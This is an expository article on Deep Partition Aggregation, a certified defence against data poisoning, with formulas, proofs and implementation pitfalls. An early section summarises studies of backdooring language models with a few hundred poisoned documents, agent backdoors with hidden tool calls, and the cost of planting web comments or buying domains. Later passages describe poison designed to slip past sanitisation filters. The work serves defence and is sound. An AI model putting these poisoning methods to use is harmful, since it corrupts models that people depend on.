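# Partition aggregation as a defence against data poisoning

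## Data poisoning and the idea of a guaranteed prediction

Partition aggregation is a way of training a machine-learning model on data that someone may have tampered with. The defender splits the training set into separate parts, trains one model on each part and combines the models' predictions by vote. Levine and Feizi (2020) introduced the method for deep neural networks in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, and it is usually called DPA. Its distinguishing feature is a proof, for each prediction, that the answer would be the same even if an attacker had added or removed up to a certain number of training examples.

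### Who tampers, and to what end

Data poisoning means adding, removing or altering training examples so that the trained model makes the errors the attacker wants. The attacker does most of the work before training, whereas the better-known kind of attack alters the input to a finished model, for instance by changing a few pixels of a photograph.

Attackers can often tamper with training data easily. Computer security traditionally draws a boundary around a system, but a learning system takes its most important input, the training data, from outside that boundary. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) points out that when the data come from users, an attacker need only open an account. Some collections scraped from the web are distributed as lists of web addresses, so anyone who buys an address on the list controls what later users download from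 it. The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) puts the cost of poisoning 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million captioned images, at roughly $60.

Attackers have different goals. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes untargeted poisoning, which lowers overall accuracy, from targeted poisoning, which causes errors on particular inputs but leaves overall performance intact, so a routine accuracy check does not detect it. A backdoor is subtler still, because it ties the error to a trigger, a pattern the attacker can later add to an input. The paper gives the example of a lane-detection system that misreads road markings whenever a traffic cone is in view.

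Label flipping often appears in the same lists, but it describes the attacker's method rather than the aim. The attacker changes only the labels, not the examples themselves. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of someone who marks spam as legitimate and legitimate mail as spam until the filter lets a chosen message through. Other attackers keep a plausible label and subtly alter the image.

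### How little poison is enough

Researchers used to measure poison as a percentage of the training set. By that measure, large language models looked fairly safe, because training sets grow with the models, and even 0.1% of a very large corpus is more text than an attacker could plausibly plant. In October 2025, a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained 72 language models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Half were trained on about 20 tokens, or word fragments, per parameter, a standard ratio, so the larger ones had far more training text. The rest, all with 600 million or 2 billion parameters, were trained on either half or double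 the standard amount, which let the team vary the amount of clean text while keeping model size fixed.

The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each corpus. Each poisoned document began with a snippet of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then random gibberish. The attack counted as a success if the model wrote normally without the trigger and produced gibberish after it. The attack failed at every model size with 100 documents and worked at every size with 250, even though the 13-billion-parameter model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest and the poison made up only 0.00016% of the larger model's training tokens. A plausible reason is that larger models learn from fewer examples, which roughly cancels the dilution from extra clean text. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 also made little difference to the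 attack during fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model.

The figure of 250 is specific to one rather easy behaviour. *SilentCall* (2026), which studies backdoors that make an AI agent issue hidden tool calls, also reports that success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the training data. But no run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a working backdoor, and success became common only from about 1,000.

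The 2025 experiments also left open whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, have since found that backdoors can survive it, and more strongly in larger models. But Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, tested a different kind of poison, a preference for one company over its rival, and found the opposite pattern. After ordinary instruction training, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while one with 709 million kept less than 15%. Whether scale helps the attacker at this stage seems to depend on what the poison teaches.

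Anthropic offers a reason for some calm in its own account of the 250-document result: attackers have always struggled less with the number of documents than with getting any document of theirs into the training set at all. Graf and colleagues tried to measure that difficulty for public comment sections. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, the web archive that supplies most of the text in open training corpora, and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. In simulation, 71.9% of planted comments survived the extraction of text from the page, and 5.5% of those then passed the usual quality filters. Multiplied together, the three figures give about 0.13% of all pages. An attacker who wants 250 documents in the final corpus would therefore have to try somewhere between 100,000 and a million pages, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated commenting. (Advertisements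 turned out to be useless for the purpose, since their content never reaches the extracted text.)

If a roughly fixed number of poisoned examples does the damage, whatever the size of the training set, then a guarantee against "1% poison" is hard to interpret, and a defender needs a guarantee against a stated number of examples, which DPA gives.

### Why a well-tested filter guarantees nothing

Many defences against data poisoning use an anomaly detector to discard training examples that look unlike the rest. It is hard to know whether this works. A developer can test the filter against every published attack, but the space of possible attacks is practically unlimited, and as Steinhardt and colleagues argue, success against known attacks does not rule out failure against new ones.

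Defences that stop known attacks have failed against new ones. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested five common filters that remove suspicious points, such as those far from the centre of their class, far from their nearest neighbours or badly fitted by the model. None of the existing attacks they tried got past these filters. They then designed new attacks to evade the filters. To beat the nearest-neighbour filter, they placed poisoned points in a tight cluster so that each had close neighbours. For other filters, they limited the search for harmful points to those the filter would keep. With 3% poisoned data, the error of a spam classifier rose from 3% to 24%, and that of a film-review classifier from 12% to 29%. A defender who had tested only against the older attacks would have had what Koh and colleagues call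 a "false sense of security".

Filters also tend to define "normal" using the same data that may be poisoned. Steinhardt and colleagues measured the effect of this on the task of telling handwritten ones from sevens, with an attacker who added poison equal to 30% of the clean data. When the filter used the true centre of each class, the error stayed at 4% or less against every attack they tried. When it had to estimate the centres from the poisoned data, as a realistic filter would, the error rose to 40%.

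### A certificate for one prediction

A defender can prove that a prediction will withstand every attack up to a given size, rather than testing attacks one by one. The size of an attack is the number of insertions plus deletions that turn the clean training set into the poisoned one. Altering an example counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion. A certificate is a number of changes that the prediction on a given input has been proved to withstand. If an email has a certificate of nine, no set of nine or fewer insertions and deletions can change its classification, even if the attacker knows the training data, the algorithm and the email in advance.

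The guarantee holds even when the defender has only a training set that may already be poisoned. A certificate of nine, computed from that data, means that if the attacker made at most nine changes, training on the clean data would have given the same prediction. The guarantee also covers backdoor attacks. Wang and Feizi (2023) note one condition in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, which is that the trigger must need poisoned training data to work. If the trigger also fools a model trained on clean data, the attack is not poisoning and the certificate does not cover it.

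The word "certified" also has an older, different meaning in this literature. Steinhardt and colleagues bound the average loss over the whole test distribution for a learner that filters outliers and then trains. The bound is approximate, and it assumes that the dataset is large enough for training error to track test error and that the filter doesn't remove clean examples that matter. For the ones and sevens, with the idealised filter and 30% poison, the bound was a 7% error rate.

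That bound is useful to someone who cares about the total number of misread digits, but much less useful to a person applying for a loan. If the same 7% held for 10,000 applicants, up to 700 decisions could be wrong, and the bound does not rule out an attacker choosing which applicants are affected. Rosenfeld and colleagues make this objection, using loans and parole as examples, and it is the main argument for certifying each prediction separately. Such certificates also need no assumption that test inputs resemble the training data. However, they guarantee less in one respect, because a certificate shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct.

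### Reading the accuracy figures

Papers on DPA often use three measures, which can be defined with a toy example. Suppose a spam filter with certificates classifies six emails as follows (the numbers are invented).

| Email | True class | Prediction | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | spam | spam | 12 |
| B | honest | honest | 7 |
| C | spam | spam | 4 |
| D | honest | honest | 1 |
| E | spam | honest | 9 |
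| F | honest | honest | 0 |

Clean accuracy is the share of test inputs that the filter classifies correctly when its training data contain no poison. Here it is five out of six, or 83%.

Certified accuracy at a given attack size is the share of inputs that are both classified correctly and certified at that size. At size 1, emails A, B, C and D qualify, so certified accuracy is 67%. At size 4, only A, B and C qualify, which lowers it to 50%, and at size 5 it drops to 33%. Email E never counts, however large its certificate, because the prediction being guaranteed is wrong.

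Median certified robustness is the largest attack size at which certified accuracy is still at least 50%. In the table it is 4.

Certified accuracy is pessimistic because it is calculated as if the attacker could choose a different set of changes, up to the full limit, for each email. A real attacker poisons the training set once, and the changes that overturn the prediction for D may not affect the prediction for F. Under any single attack of size 4, this filter would still classify at least half of the six emails correctly. The certificates are also lower bounds, so the prediction for an email with a certificate of 1 might survive twenty changes.

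On real data, certified robustness varies widely. Levine and Feizi reached a median of 509 on MNIST, a set of 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, but only 9 on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small colour photographs. Known attacks on language models used hundreds of examples, far more than a certificate of 9 covers, although results for language models do not carry over directly to image classifiers.

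### Where the method came from

The voting is much older than the proof. In bagging, a standard technique from the 1990s, each model trains on its own random sample of the training set, drawn with replacement, and the models then vote. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2011), in *Bagging Classifiers for Fighting Poisoning Attacks in Adversarial Classification Tasks*, reasoned that poisoned examples are a kind of outlier, and that bagging was already known to blunt outliers. They tried it on a widely used spam filter and on a detector of web intrusions, and called the outcome promising but "preliminary". They offered no proof, and bagging does not lend itself to an easy one, because the samples overlap. If each sample is as large as the training set, a given example turns up in about 63% of them, so a single poisoned example can reach most of the voters. (Certificates for bagging came only in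 2020.)

The proof technique came from work on altered inputs. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, considered an attacker who may alter a few pixels of an image. Their defence classifies many copies of the image, each with most of its pixels blanked out at random, and takes the consensus. The altered pixels appear in only a few of these copies, so they can change only a limited number of votes. A concurrent method scrambled pixels with random noise instead of blanking them, which left the classifier unable to tell genuine pixels from noise. On the median ImageNet photograph, that method could guarantee its prediction against one altered pixel, while ablation could guarantee it against 16.

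Rosenfeld and colleagues applied the noise version to training data. In principle, their method flips each training label at random with a fixed probability, trains a classifier on the result, repeats this many times, and takes the majority answer. Training that many classifiers would take too much computation, so they used linear classifiers, for which they could calculate a bound on the vote without running it. No earlier method had certified individual predictions against any form of poisoning. In distinguishing dogs from fish, their method kept certified accuracy at 81.3% against an attacker who could reduce an undefended classifier's accuracy to below 1%. The certificate covered only changed labels, however, and the final classifier had to be linear.

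DPA adapts ablation to data poisoning, as Rosenfeld and colleagues adapted noise, with whole training examples in place of pixels. It works with deep networks and allows for attackers who insert or delete any examples they like. The defender divides the training set into parts that share no examples, assigning each example to a part based on that example alone. The defender then trains one model on each part and takes the answer with the most votes. Adding or removing an example affects only one part, and so changes at most one vote, so an attacker must tamper with many examples to overturn a wide lead.

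## Splitting the data and training the base learners

DPA's guarantee holds only if the training code confines each changed example to a single base model. A programmer can easily break that separation by accident, even by using a single average taken over the whole training set. The accuracy figures would still look normal.

### What counts as one change

The defender first decides what the attacker can change in a single step. For Levine and Feizi this unit was one labelled image, but other units are possible. Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the general condition in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*. The partition of an object that may be poisoned can depend on the object itself and on data known to be clean, but never on the value of another object that may be poisoned. In the graphs they study, an object is a link between two nodes or the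 label on a node.

| Unit | What the hash reads | What the certificate counts |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled example | the example | insertions and deletions (an alteration is two) |
| Label | the input without its label | changed labels |
| Link in a graph | the trusted features of the two nodes it joins | links added or removed (a moved link is two) |
| User or source | the account name or web domain | accounts or domains with any changed data |

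The last row follows from the same condition, although Gosch and colleagues do not discuss it. It matters whenever an attacker can gain control of many examples at once. Someone who buys a lapsed web domain, for example, may control thousands of images, and a certificate of nine images does not protect against that. If the defender hashes the domain name instead, all of those images fall into one partition and the purchase counts as one change. The guarantee still covers single images, since nine altered images can come from at most nine domains. The drawback is that partitions become uneven when a few large sites supply much of the data. If the defender hashes account names, a certificate of nine accounts gives little protection where accounts are free to open.

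When one unit can affect several partitions, the certificate shrinks in proportion. Gosch and colleagues write *d* for the largest number of partitions that one poisoned object can affect. If the prediction is guaranteed to stay the same with up to 12 altered base models and *d* is 3, the guarantee covers four poisoned objects. In DPA, *d* is 1. Some later methods, such as the one in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022), deliberately raise it by letting the training subsets overlap.

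### Assigning each example by its own content

A hash function turns a piece of data into a whole number, and always gives the same number for the same data. DPA divides that number by k, the number of partitions, and uses the remainder to choose the partition. In symbols, partition i of a training set T is

P_i = { t in T : h(t) ≡ i (mod k) }

where h(t) is the hash of example t. For images, Levine and Feizi simply added up the pixel values. Suppose the pixels of a handwritten digit sum to 27,413 and k is 1,200. Dividing leaves a remainder of 1,013, so the digit belongs to partition 1,013 whatever else is in the training set.

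The hash does not have to be secret, because the certificate covers the worst case, in which every poisoned image reaches a different base model. If two poisoned images reach the same model, the attacker affects one fewer model.

The hash should spread the examples fairly evenly, because a base model with very few examples learns badly. Levine and Feizi therefore recommend a hash whose values range well beyond k. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels with values up to 255, so its pixel values can sum to almost 200,000. Gosch and colleagues used MD5, a standard function that scrambles any string of bytes into a very large number. It spreads the data well even when simple sums would bunch together.

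Preprocessing does no harm if each example is processed independently of the others. Levine and Feizi's third dataset, GTSRB, contains photographs of German traffic signs, from 15×15 to 250×250 pixels in size. They resized all the photographs to 48×48 for training but computed the hash from the originals so that the certificates would apply to those.

### Why position in the file is not safe

A programmer might more naturally assign the examples to partitions in rotation, the first to partition 1, the second to partition 2 and so on. With nine examples, A to I, and three partitions, an attacker could insert one example, X, between D and E.

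| Partition | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, D, G | A, D, F, I |
| 2 | B, E, H | B, X, G |
| 3 | C, F, I | C, E, H |

Every example after X has moved one place. This single insertion changes the contents of all three partitions, so all three base models may vote differently. With 1,200 partitions and a long file, an insertion near the start could alter every model. Cutting the file into consecutive blocks of fixed size fails in the same way, because the last example in each block moves into the next.

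Shuffling the data before splitting it by position does not help, even with a fixed random seed (the number from which a program generates its random choices). The seed fixes how the program rearranges a list of a given length, so adding one example may produce a very different order. Ordinary tools for random splits and cross-validation therefore do not give a DPA split. Splitting by position is safe only when the attacker cannot alter the list, as in the label-only setting, where Levine and Feizi split the images by their sorted order.

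### Making training repeatable

The base learner must also be a deterministic function of the partition as an unordered set, meaning that the same examples must always produce the same model, regardless of their order. This is because the proof compares training on the clean data with training on the poisoned data, and it works only if every untouched partition gives the same base model in both.

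Neural networks normally start from random weights, see the examples in random batches and often train on randomly cropped copies of the images. To make training deterministic, Levine and Feizi sorted the examples in each partition by pixel values and label, so that their order in the file had no effect, and set the random seed at the start of each base model's training.

The program has to reset the random seed for every partition. If it sets the seed only once and trains the models in sequence, an extra example in the first partition can use up extra random numbers, and every later model then starts from different weights. Even with a fixed seed, the trained weights may differ between runs because some operations on graphics processors add numbers in a varying order. The defender can check for this by training on one partition twice and comparing the results. Both precautions are based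 on reasoning rather than reported cases.

Levine and Feizi also trained DPA on three image datasets to compare using the same seed for all partitions with using a different seed for each. The guarantee holds either way, as long as the seed does not depend on the data.

| Dataset | k | Clean accuracy, same seed | Clean accuracy, distinct seeds | Median certified robustness, same / distinct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
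| MNIST | 1,200 | 95.33% | 95.85% | 443 / 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 92.90% | 93.36% | 513 / 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.14% | 70.16% | 9 / 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.24% | 55.65% | 5 / 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 43.96% | 44.52% | none |
| GTSRB | 50 | 88.59% | 89.20% | 20 / 20 |
| GTSRB | 100 | 54.98% | 55.90% | 3 / 4 |

Distinct seeds raised clean accuracy in all seven settings, by less than one percentage point each time, but made no consistent difference to certified robustness. Levine and Feizi's explanation is that a shared seed makes the base models err on the same images. If all the models made identical mistakes, the ensemble would be no more accurate than a single model. The seed controls the random cropping, among other things, and with as few as 20 to 50 images in a partition, using the same pattern of crops may bias all the models in the same way. Levine and Feizi found the effect somewhat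 surprising because the models share no training data. They chose to use each partition's number as its seed, which takes no extra computation.

### Leaks between partitions

A single poisoned example can affect every base model if the models share anything computed from the whole training set, even when the split is correct and training is repeatable.

Levine and Feizi document a leak of this kind in code they had borrowed from Gidaris and colleagues. The code normalised images by shifting and rescaling their pixel values, using an average and a spread taken from the entire training set even when it trained on a small subset. Levine and Feizi called the error minor and computed these constants separately for each partition. With photographs the effect is tiny, because one image among 50,000 can move the average brightness by at most a fifty-thousandth of the full range. But the proof requires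 exactly identical models. In a table of incomes, where values have no upper limit, one extreme entry could compress all the legitimate values into a narrow range in every partition at once.

A shared vocabulary can also let one corrupt example affect several partitions. *Fixed-Set Robustness in Programming by Example* (Si and Zhang, 2026) applies partition voting to software that infers a small program from a few examples, such as one that turns full names into surnames. The software searches a list of candidate programs, some of which contain fixed pieces of text taken from the examples. Si and Zhang warn that if the software collected those pieces from examples that might be corrupt, one bad row could change the candidates available to several partitions, and the certificate would no longer hold. They therefore fixed the vocabulary before the split, using clean examples. They acknowledge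 that this favours the defence, because the attacker cannot introduce new pieces of text. A defender with no clean examples would have to write the vocabulary by hand or build one inside each partition. By the same reasoning, word counts or a tokenizer computed from a whole text corpus would create the same problem.

A defender can greatly improve accuracy by training one network on all the images, without their labels, and letting every base model build on its features. Levine and Feizi did this only for attackers who can change labels but not images, because the unlabelled data are then trustworthy. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) gives the same justification. If the attacker can also insert images, one image could change the shared network and with it all k votes. A network trained earlier on other data avoids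 this problem, but only if those data were clean, since the certificate does not count poison in them.

Several more leaks follow by reasoning from the same condition, without a documented case.

- **Shared tuning.** Developers often try several learning rates or training lengths and keep whichever scores best on held-out data. If those data may be poisoned, one example could tip a close comparison and so change every base model. The defender can fix the settings in advance, tune on trusted data, or make tuning an automatic step inside each partition. Levine and Feizi took most of their MNIST settings from published work.
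- **Duplicated records.** Exact copies of an example have the same hash and stay together. Near-copies usually do not, so if one forged news story reaches the training set through 30 websites in slightly different wording, it may affect 30 base models. The certificate remains true, but it counts 30 changes where the attacker made one.
- **Removing near-duplicates.** A program that compares examples across the whole training set may keep the attacker's new example and discard similar honest ones from several other partitions.
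- **Filtering outliers.** A filter that estimates what is normal from all the data has the same fault, so a defender who wants both a filter and a certificate should run the filter separately within each partition.

To look for leaks, the defender can list everything a base learner reads apart from its own partition, including constants, vocabularies, settings and starting weights, and ask whether a training example could have influenced each item. The defender can also test for leaks directly by inserting one example, rerunning everything from the raw files, and comparing the trained models. At most one model should differ, and none should if the defender only reorders the file. The inserted example should have extreme values, an unknown word or a close resemblance to existing records, because a bland example may not trigger the leak. Failing the test proves that there is a leak, but passing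 doesn't rule out leaks that other examples would trigger. The test is practical for small ensembles. At Levine and Feizi's training speeds, the 50 base models for CIFAR-10 take about 75 minutes on one graphics processor.

### A ready-made implementation

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a Python library of attacks and defences for machine learning, implements DPA as the class DeepPartitionEnsemble. The user supplies either one model definition for all partitions or a list with one model per partition. The default is 50 partitions, and the default hash is the sum of the input values modulo the number of partitions, much as in Levine and Feizi's experiments. Users can also supply their own hash.

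The default split meets the condition, since each example's partition depends only on its own values, provided those values were not computed using other examples. If the user has already normalised the images with constants from the whole training set, one inserted image shifts every sum slightly and may move some clean images into another partition. Scaling pixels to between 0 and 1, a common habit, preserves the guarantee but can leave many partitions empty. The sum for an MNIST digit then cannot exceed 784, so with 1,200 partitions at least 415 would stay empty. Hashing the raw pixel values avoids both problems.

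The class accepts separate training settings for individual partitions (the documented examples are batch size and number of passes through the data), but it has no documented option for sorting the examples or setting a seed for each partition. A user who wants DPA's guarantee would have to sort the data beforehand and start each model's training from its own fixed seed, perhaps by training the models one at a time outside the class.

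The toolbox can combine the base models' outputs by counting votes or by adding the probabilities the models assign to each class. DPA's certificate applies to the vote count. The documentation lists no function that computes the certificate, but the prediction method can return each base model's output separately, so the user can count the votes.

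## Counting the votes and computing the certificate

DPA computes a certificate from the votes alone. The defender runs the input through all k base models, counts how many predict each class, and puts the counts into one formula. This takes almost no time beyond the prediction, and the same trained models can be used for any number of inputs. The certificate always holds, whereas some related defences train on random samples of the data and their certificates have a small chance of error. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* points out that this chance accumulates as new inputs arrive.

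### The formula

In Levine and Feizi's Theorem 1, the certificate for an input x is

ρ(x) = ⌊ ( n_c(x) − max over c' ≠ c of [ n_c'(x) + 1(c' < c) ] ) / 2 ⌋

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| T | the training set the defender has |
| x | the input to classify |
| n_c(x) | the number of base models that vote for class c on input x |
| c | the winning class; if classes tie, the one with the smallest number wins |
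| c' | any other class |
| 1(c' < c) | 1 if the rival has a smaller class number than the winner, otherwise 0 |
| ⌊ ⌋ | round down to a whole number |
| ρ(x) | the certificate |

By the theorem, if another training set U differs from T by at most ρ(x) insertions and deletions, the ensemble trained on U also outputs c for x.

The defender first adds one to the vote count of each rival class whose number is smaller than the winner's, because ties go to the smaller number and such a rival needs only to draw level to win. The defender then subtracts the largest adjusted rival count from the winner's count, halves the result and rounds down.

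### Why it holds

Let r be the attack size, which is the number of examples that belong to T or to U but not to both.

1. An example that belongs to both sets goes to the same partition in both, because its hash depends only on the example itself. A partition can differ between T and U only if at least one of the r changed examples hashes to it, so at most r partitions differ.
2. The base learner is deterministic, so every unchanged partition yields the same model, which casts the same vote on x. At most r votes change.
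3. A changed vote hurts the winner most when it moves from c to a rival c'. The winner loses one vote and the rival gains one, which narrows the gap by two. After r changes, c still has at least n_c(x) − r votes, and c' has at most n_c'(x) + r.
4. The answer remains c if n_c(x) − r ≥ n_c'(x) + r + 1(c' < c) for every rival. Put another way, 2r must not exceed n_c(x) − n_c'(x) − 1(c' < c). The largest whole number r that satisfies this for every rival is ρ(x).

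The proof relies only on the hash and on repeatable training, so it would work equally well for decision trees and for data from any source.

### A worked vote

Suppose 50 base models classify a handwritten digit, with classes numbered 0 to 9 to match the digits. Thirty models vote for class 3, twelve for class 5 and eight for class 1. Class 1 has a smaller number than the winning class, so one is added to its count, making it 9. Class 5 has a larger number, so its count stays at 12. The largest rival count is therefore 12, and the certificate is (30 − 12)/2 = 9.

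| | Votes for 3 | Votes for 5 | Votes for 1 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 30 | 12 | 8 | 3 |
| After 9 changes | 21 | 21 | 8 | 3, on the tie rule |
| After 10 changes | 20 | 22 | 8 | 5 |

If the two rivals swap vote counts, so that 1 has twelve votes and 5 has eight, the vote margin is still 18. But 1 now counts as having 13 votes, and (30 − 13)/2 = 8.5 rounds down to 8.

| | Votes for 3 | Votes for 1 | Votes for 5 | Answer |
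|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 30 | 12 | 8 | 3 |
| After 8 changes | 22 | 20 | 8 | 3 |
| After 9 changes | 21 | 21 | 8 | 1, on the tie rule |

The tie rule affects the certificate only when the margin is even. When the margin is odd, rounding down gives the same certificate whichever class would win a tie.

The ten changes in the first table work only if each one reaches a model that voted for 3. If the attacker converted all eight models that voted for 1 and two that voted for 3, the 3 would still win by 28 to 22. However, an attacker who knows the hash can easily choose which models to reach. With the pixel-sum hash, slightly brightening one pixel of an inserted image moves the image to the next partition.

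Other papers write the same result differently. *Improved Certified Defenses* uses shares of the vote, so each change can narrow the gap by at most 2/k. In the first example, the gap is 36 percentage points (60% minus 24%) and each change closes at most 4, which again gives nine changes. Gosch and colleagues call the certificate the "robust margin". Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, require a lead of at least one more than twice the number of changes. This version is safe under any fixed tie rule, but it gives 8 in both examples, one less than Theorem 1 allows in the first. They also use k for the number of changes rather than the number of partitions, so copying their formula can cause mistakes.

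### Why no certificate exceeds k/2

A unanimous vote gives the largest possible lead. If all 50 models answer 0, the certificate is 50/2 = 25. If all 50 answer 3, it is only 24, because classes 0, 1 and 2 have no votes but need only a tie to win. A program that compares the winner only with classes that received votes would wrongly report 25 in this case, so the comparison has to include every class.

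The limit of k/2 comes from voting itself, not from a weakness in the proof. An attacker who controls 26 of 50 models can decide the answer whatever the other 24 do. *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) proves the equivalent limit for voting ensembles in general, including those whose training samples overlap. If nothing is known about the models except their training samples and their votes, no guarantee holds once the poisoned examples can reach more than half of the models.

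Collecting more data does not raise the limit, because it depends on k and not on the size of the training set. With 50 partitions, no prediction can have a certificate above 25. Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents were enough to poison the language models in their experiments. To withstand that many insertions, a classifier needs at least 500 partitions, even if every model agrees.

Real ensembles are far from unanimous. Levine and Feizi's median certificate on MNIST with 1,200 partitions is 448, so the right answer led every rival by at least 896 votes on at least half of the test digits. With 3,000 partitions, the largest possible certificate rises from 600 to 1,500, but the median rises only to 509, because each model learns from fewer digits and the models disagree more.

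### Nine changes, four altered examples

Altering an example counts as two changes, because the old version disappears from one partition and the new version usually appears in another. A certificate of nine therefore covers only four altered examples. Five altered images could affect ten models, which is enough to overturn the prediction in the first example above. Chen and colleagues count mixed attacks in the same way, so three insertions and three alterations add up to nine changes, the most that this certificate covers.

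An alteration that leaves the hash unchanged affects only one model, because both versions belong to the same partition. The most important case is a changed label. The pixel-sum hash ignores the label, so a mislabelled image stays in the same partition, and a certificate of nine covers nine changed labels. If the defender hashes the image and label together, a changed label can affect two partitions, and the same certificate covers only four changed labels.

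The unit of attack size matters when comparing results. *PECAN* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2023) reports attack sizes as the percentage of training examples the attacker modifies. It requires a certificate equal to 0.2% of the training set to count a prediction as certified against 0.1% modification. The same result therefore looks half as strong on a graph labelled in modifications as on one labelled in insertions and deletions.

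### What stays the same

The theorem applies to wrong answers as well as right ones. If a wrong answer has a certificate of nine, a developer who notices the mistake cannot correct it by adding nine well-chosen examples or removing nine bad ones.

Certified accuracy counts only correct predictions because a useless classifier can still have large certificates. For example, if the base learner ignores its data and always predicts 0, the vote is unanimous on every input, and each prediction has the largest possible certificate, k/2.

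The vote counts can also change a lot while the answer stays the same. In the first worked example, nine changed votes turn a 30-12 lead into a 21-21 tie. If a system sends predictions with narrow leads to a human reviewer, an attacker could trigger many reviews without changing any certified answer.

For some uses, a guarantee against any change in the output is stricter than necessary. Ghitu and Wicker distinguish stability, meaning that the output does not change, from validity, meaning that the attacker cannot produce a particular harmful output. They have text generation in mind, where many different wordings are harmless, but the distinction also applies to digits. Suppose that 22 models vote for 3, 21 for 5 and 7 for 1. The certificate is 0, because moving a single vote from 3 to 5 changes the answer. Making the ensemble answer 1 takes ten changes. After nine, 1 has at most 16 votes,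 and the other 34 are split between 3 and 5, so one of those must have at least 17. A tenth change can bring 1 to 17 votes, which is enough to win on the tie rule. If 1 is the only dangerous answer, the defender can therefore guarantee safety against nine changes, even though the certificate is 0. Ghitu and Wicker provide an algorithm that calculates this number for any chosen answer.

### When the data may already be poisoned

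The guarantee also holds for a training set that is already poisoned, because the proof compares two training sets without assuming that either is clean. If the attacker inserted nine examples, deleting them restores the clean data, so the distance between the two sets is nine in either direction. Zhang and colleagues prove this reversed guarantee as a separate theorem for their method, which builds on DPA.

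The reversed guarantee applies alongside the original one, and each has its own limit on the number of changes. A certificate of nine computed from the present data covers up to nine changes the attacker has already made and up to nine more made before the defender retrains. After retraining, the new certificate may be much smaller.

However, a large certificate is not evidence that the data are clean. Suppose an attacker makes 20 changes to the training set in the first worked example, and each one turns a vote for 3 into a vote for 5. The result is 32 votes for 5, 10 for 3 and 8 for 1. The ensemble now predicts 5 with a certificate of (32 − 11)/2, which rounds down to 10. This certificate is valid, but it only guarantees that the clean data would have given the answer 5 if the attacker made at most 10 changes, and this attacker made 20.

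The defender therefore has to use other evidence, such as the number of contributors or the price of buying web domains, to estimate how many changes an attacker could have made. The certificate shows which predictions would stay the same under an attack of that size, but not whether the estimate is right.

### Inputs that carry a trigger

Adding a backdoor trigger to an image, such as a small white square in the corner, creates a different input. The certificate for the plain image does not cover the image with the trigger, because the base models may vote differently on the two. The defender has to compute a certificate for the image that arrives. This takes no extra work, since the defender counts the votes on every input anyway and does not need to know whether it contains a trigger.

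If the image with the square has a certificate at least as large as the attack size, the poison did not determine the answer. The guarantee still depends on Wang and Feizi's condition that the trigger must not fool models trained on clean data.

Zhang and colleagues' experiment with malware shows how much this condition can matter. They poisoned 0.1% of the training examples in EMBER, a large collection of software samples, and then changed up to three features of malicious programs to make them look harmless. The attack succeeded in 67.16% of cases without a defence and in 33.91% against DPA with 3,000 partitions, even though the team counted only predictions whose certificates were large enough to cover the poison. Theorem 1 therefore implies that an ensemble trained on clean data would also have misclassified those programs. The altered features were enough to cause these errors without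 the poison, so the attacks do not contradict the guarantee.

Zhang and colleagues' method, PECAN, also covers triggers. It checks whether each base model's answer would stay the same under any change to the input up to a stated size, and the model abstains if PECAN cannot prove this. The certificate treats every abstaining model as though the attacker controlled it. In the first worked example, if four of the thirty models that voted for 3 abstained, the certificate would fall from 9 to (26 − 12 − 4)/2 = 5. On the malware task, PECAN reduced successful attacks to 2.19%. However, it left the ensemble without a sufficiently large certificate on 56.42% of the clean test set, compared with 5.20% for DPA, so a malware scanner using it would need a good fallback for ordinary files.

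### One attack against many inputs

Certified accuracy is pessimistic because it gives the attacker a fresh budget for every test input. Suppose that 25 of an ensemble's 50 models classify one digit correctly, the other 25 classify a second digit correctly, and both predictions win with a certificate of 6. An attacker can overturn either prediction with seven changes, but at least six of them must reach models that support the right answer. No model supports the right answer for both digits, so overturning both predictions would take at least twelve such changes, which exceeds a budget of seven. Certified accuracy at attack size seven nevertheless counts both predictions as lost.

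Chen and colleagues argue that this count often greatly understates the robustness of a whole test set, and they compute how many predictions a single attack can change at once.

### Where the bound is loose

Theorem 1 assumes that one changed example can make a base model give whatever answer the attacker wants. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks*, call this the "unit-cost assumption". It means the defender doesn't have to analyse how neural networks respond to their training data, but it is often far too pessimistic. When DPA splits CIFAR-10 into 50 partitions, each model trains on about 1,000 photographs, and adding one more will rarely make it classify a ship as a frog.

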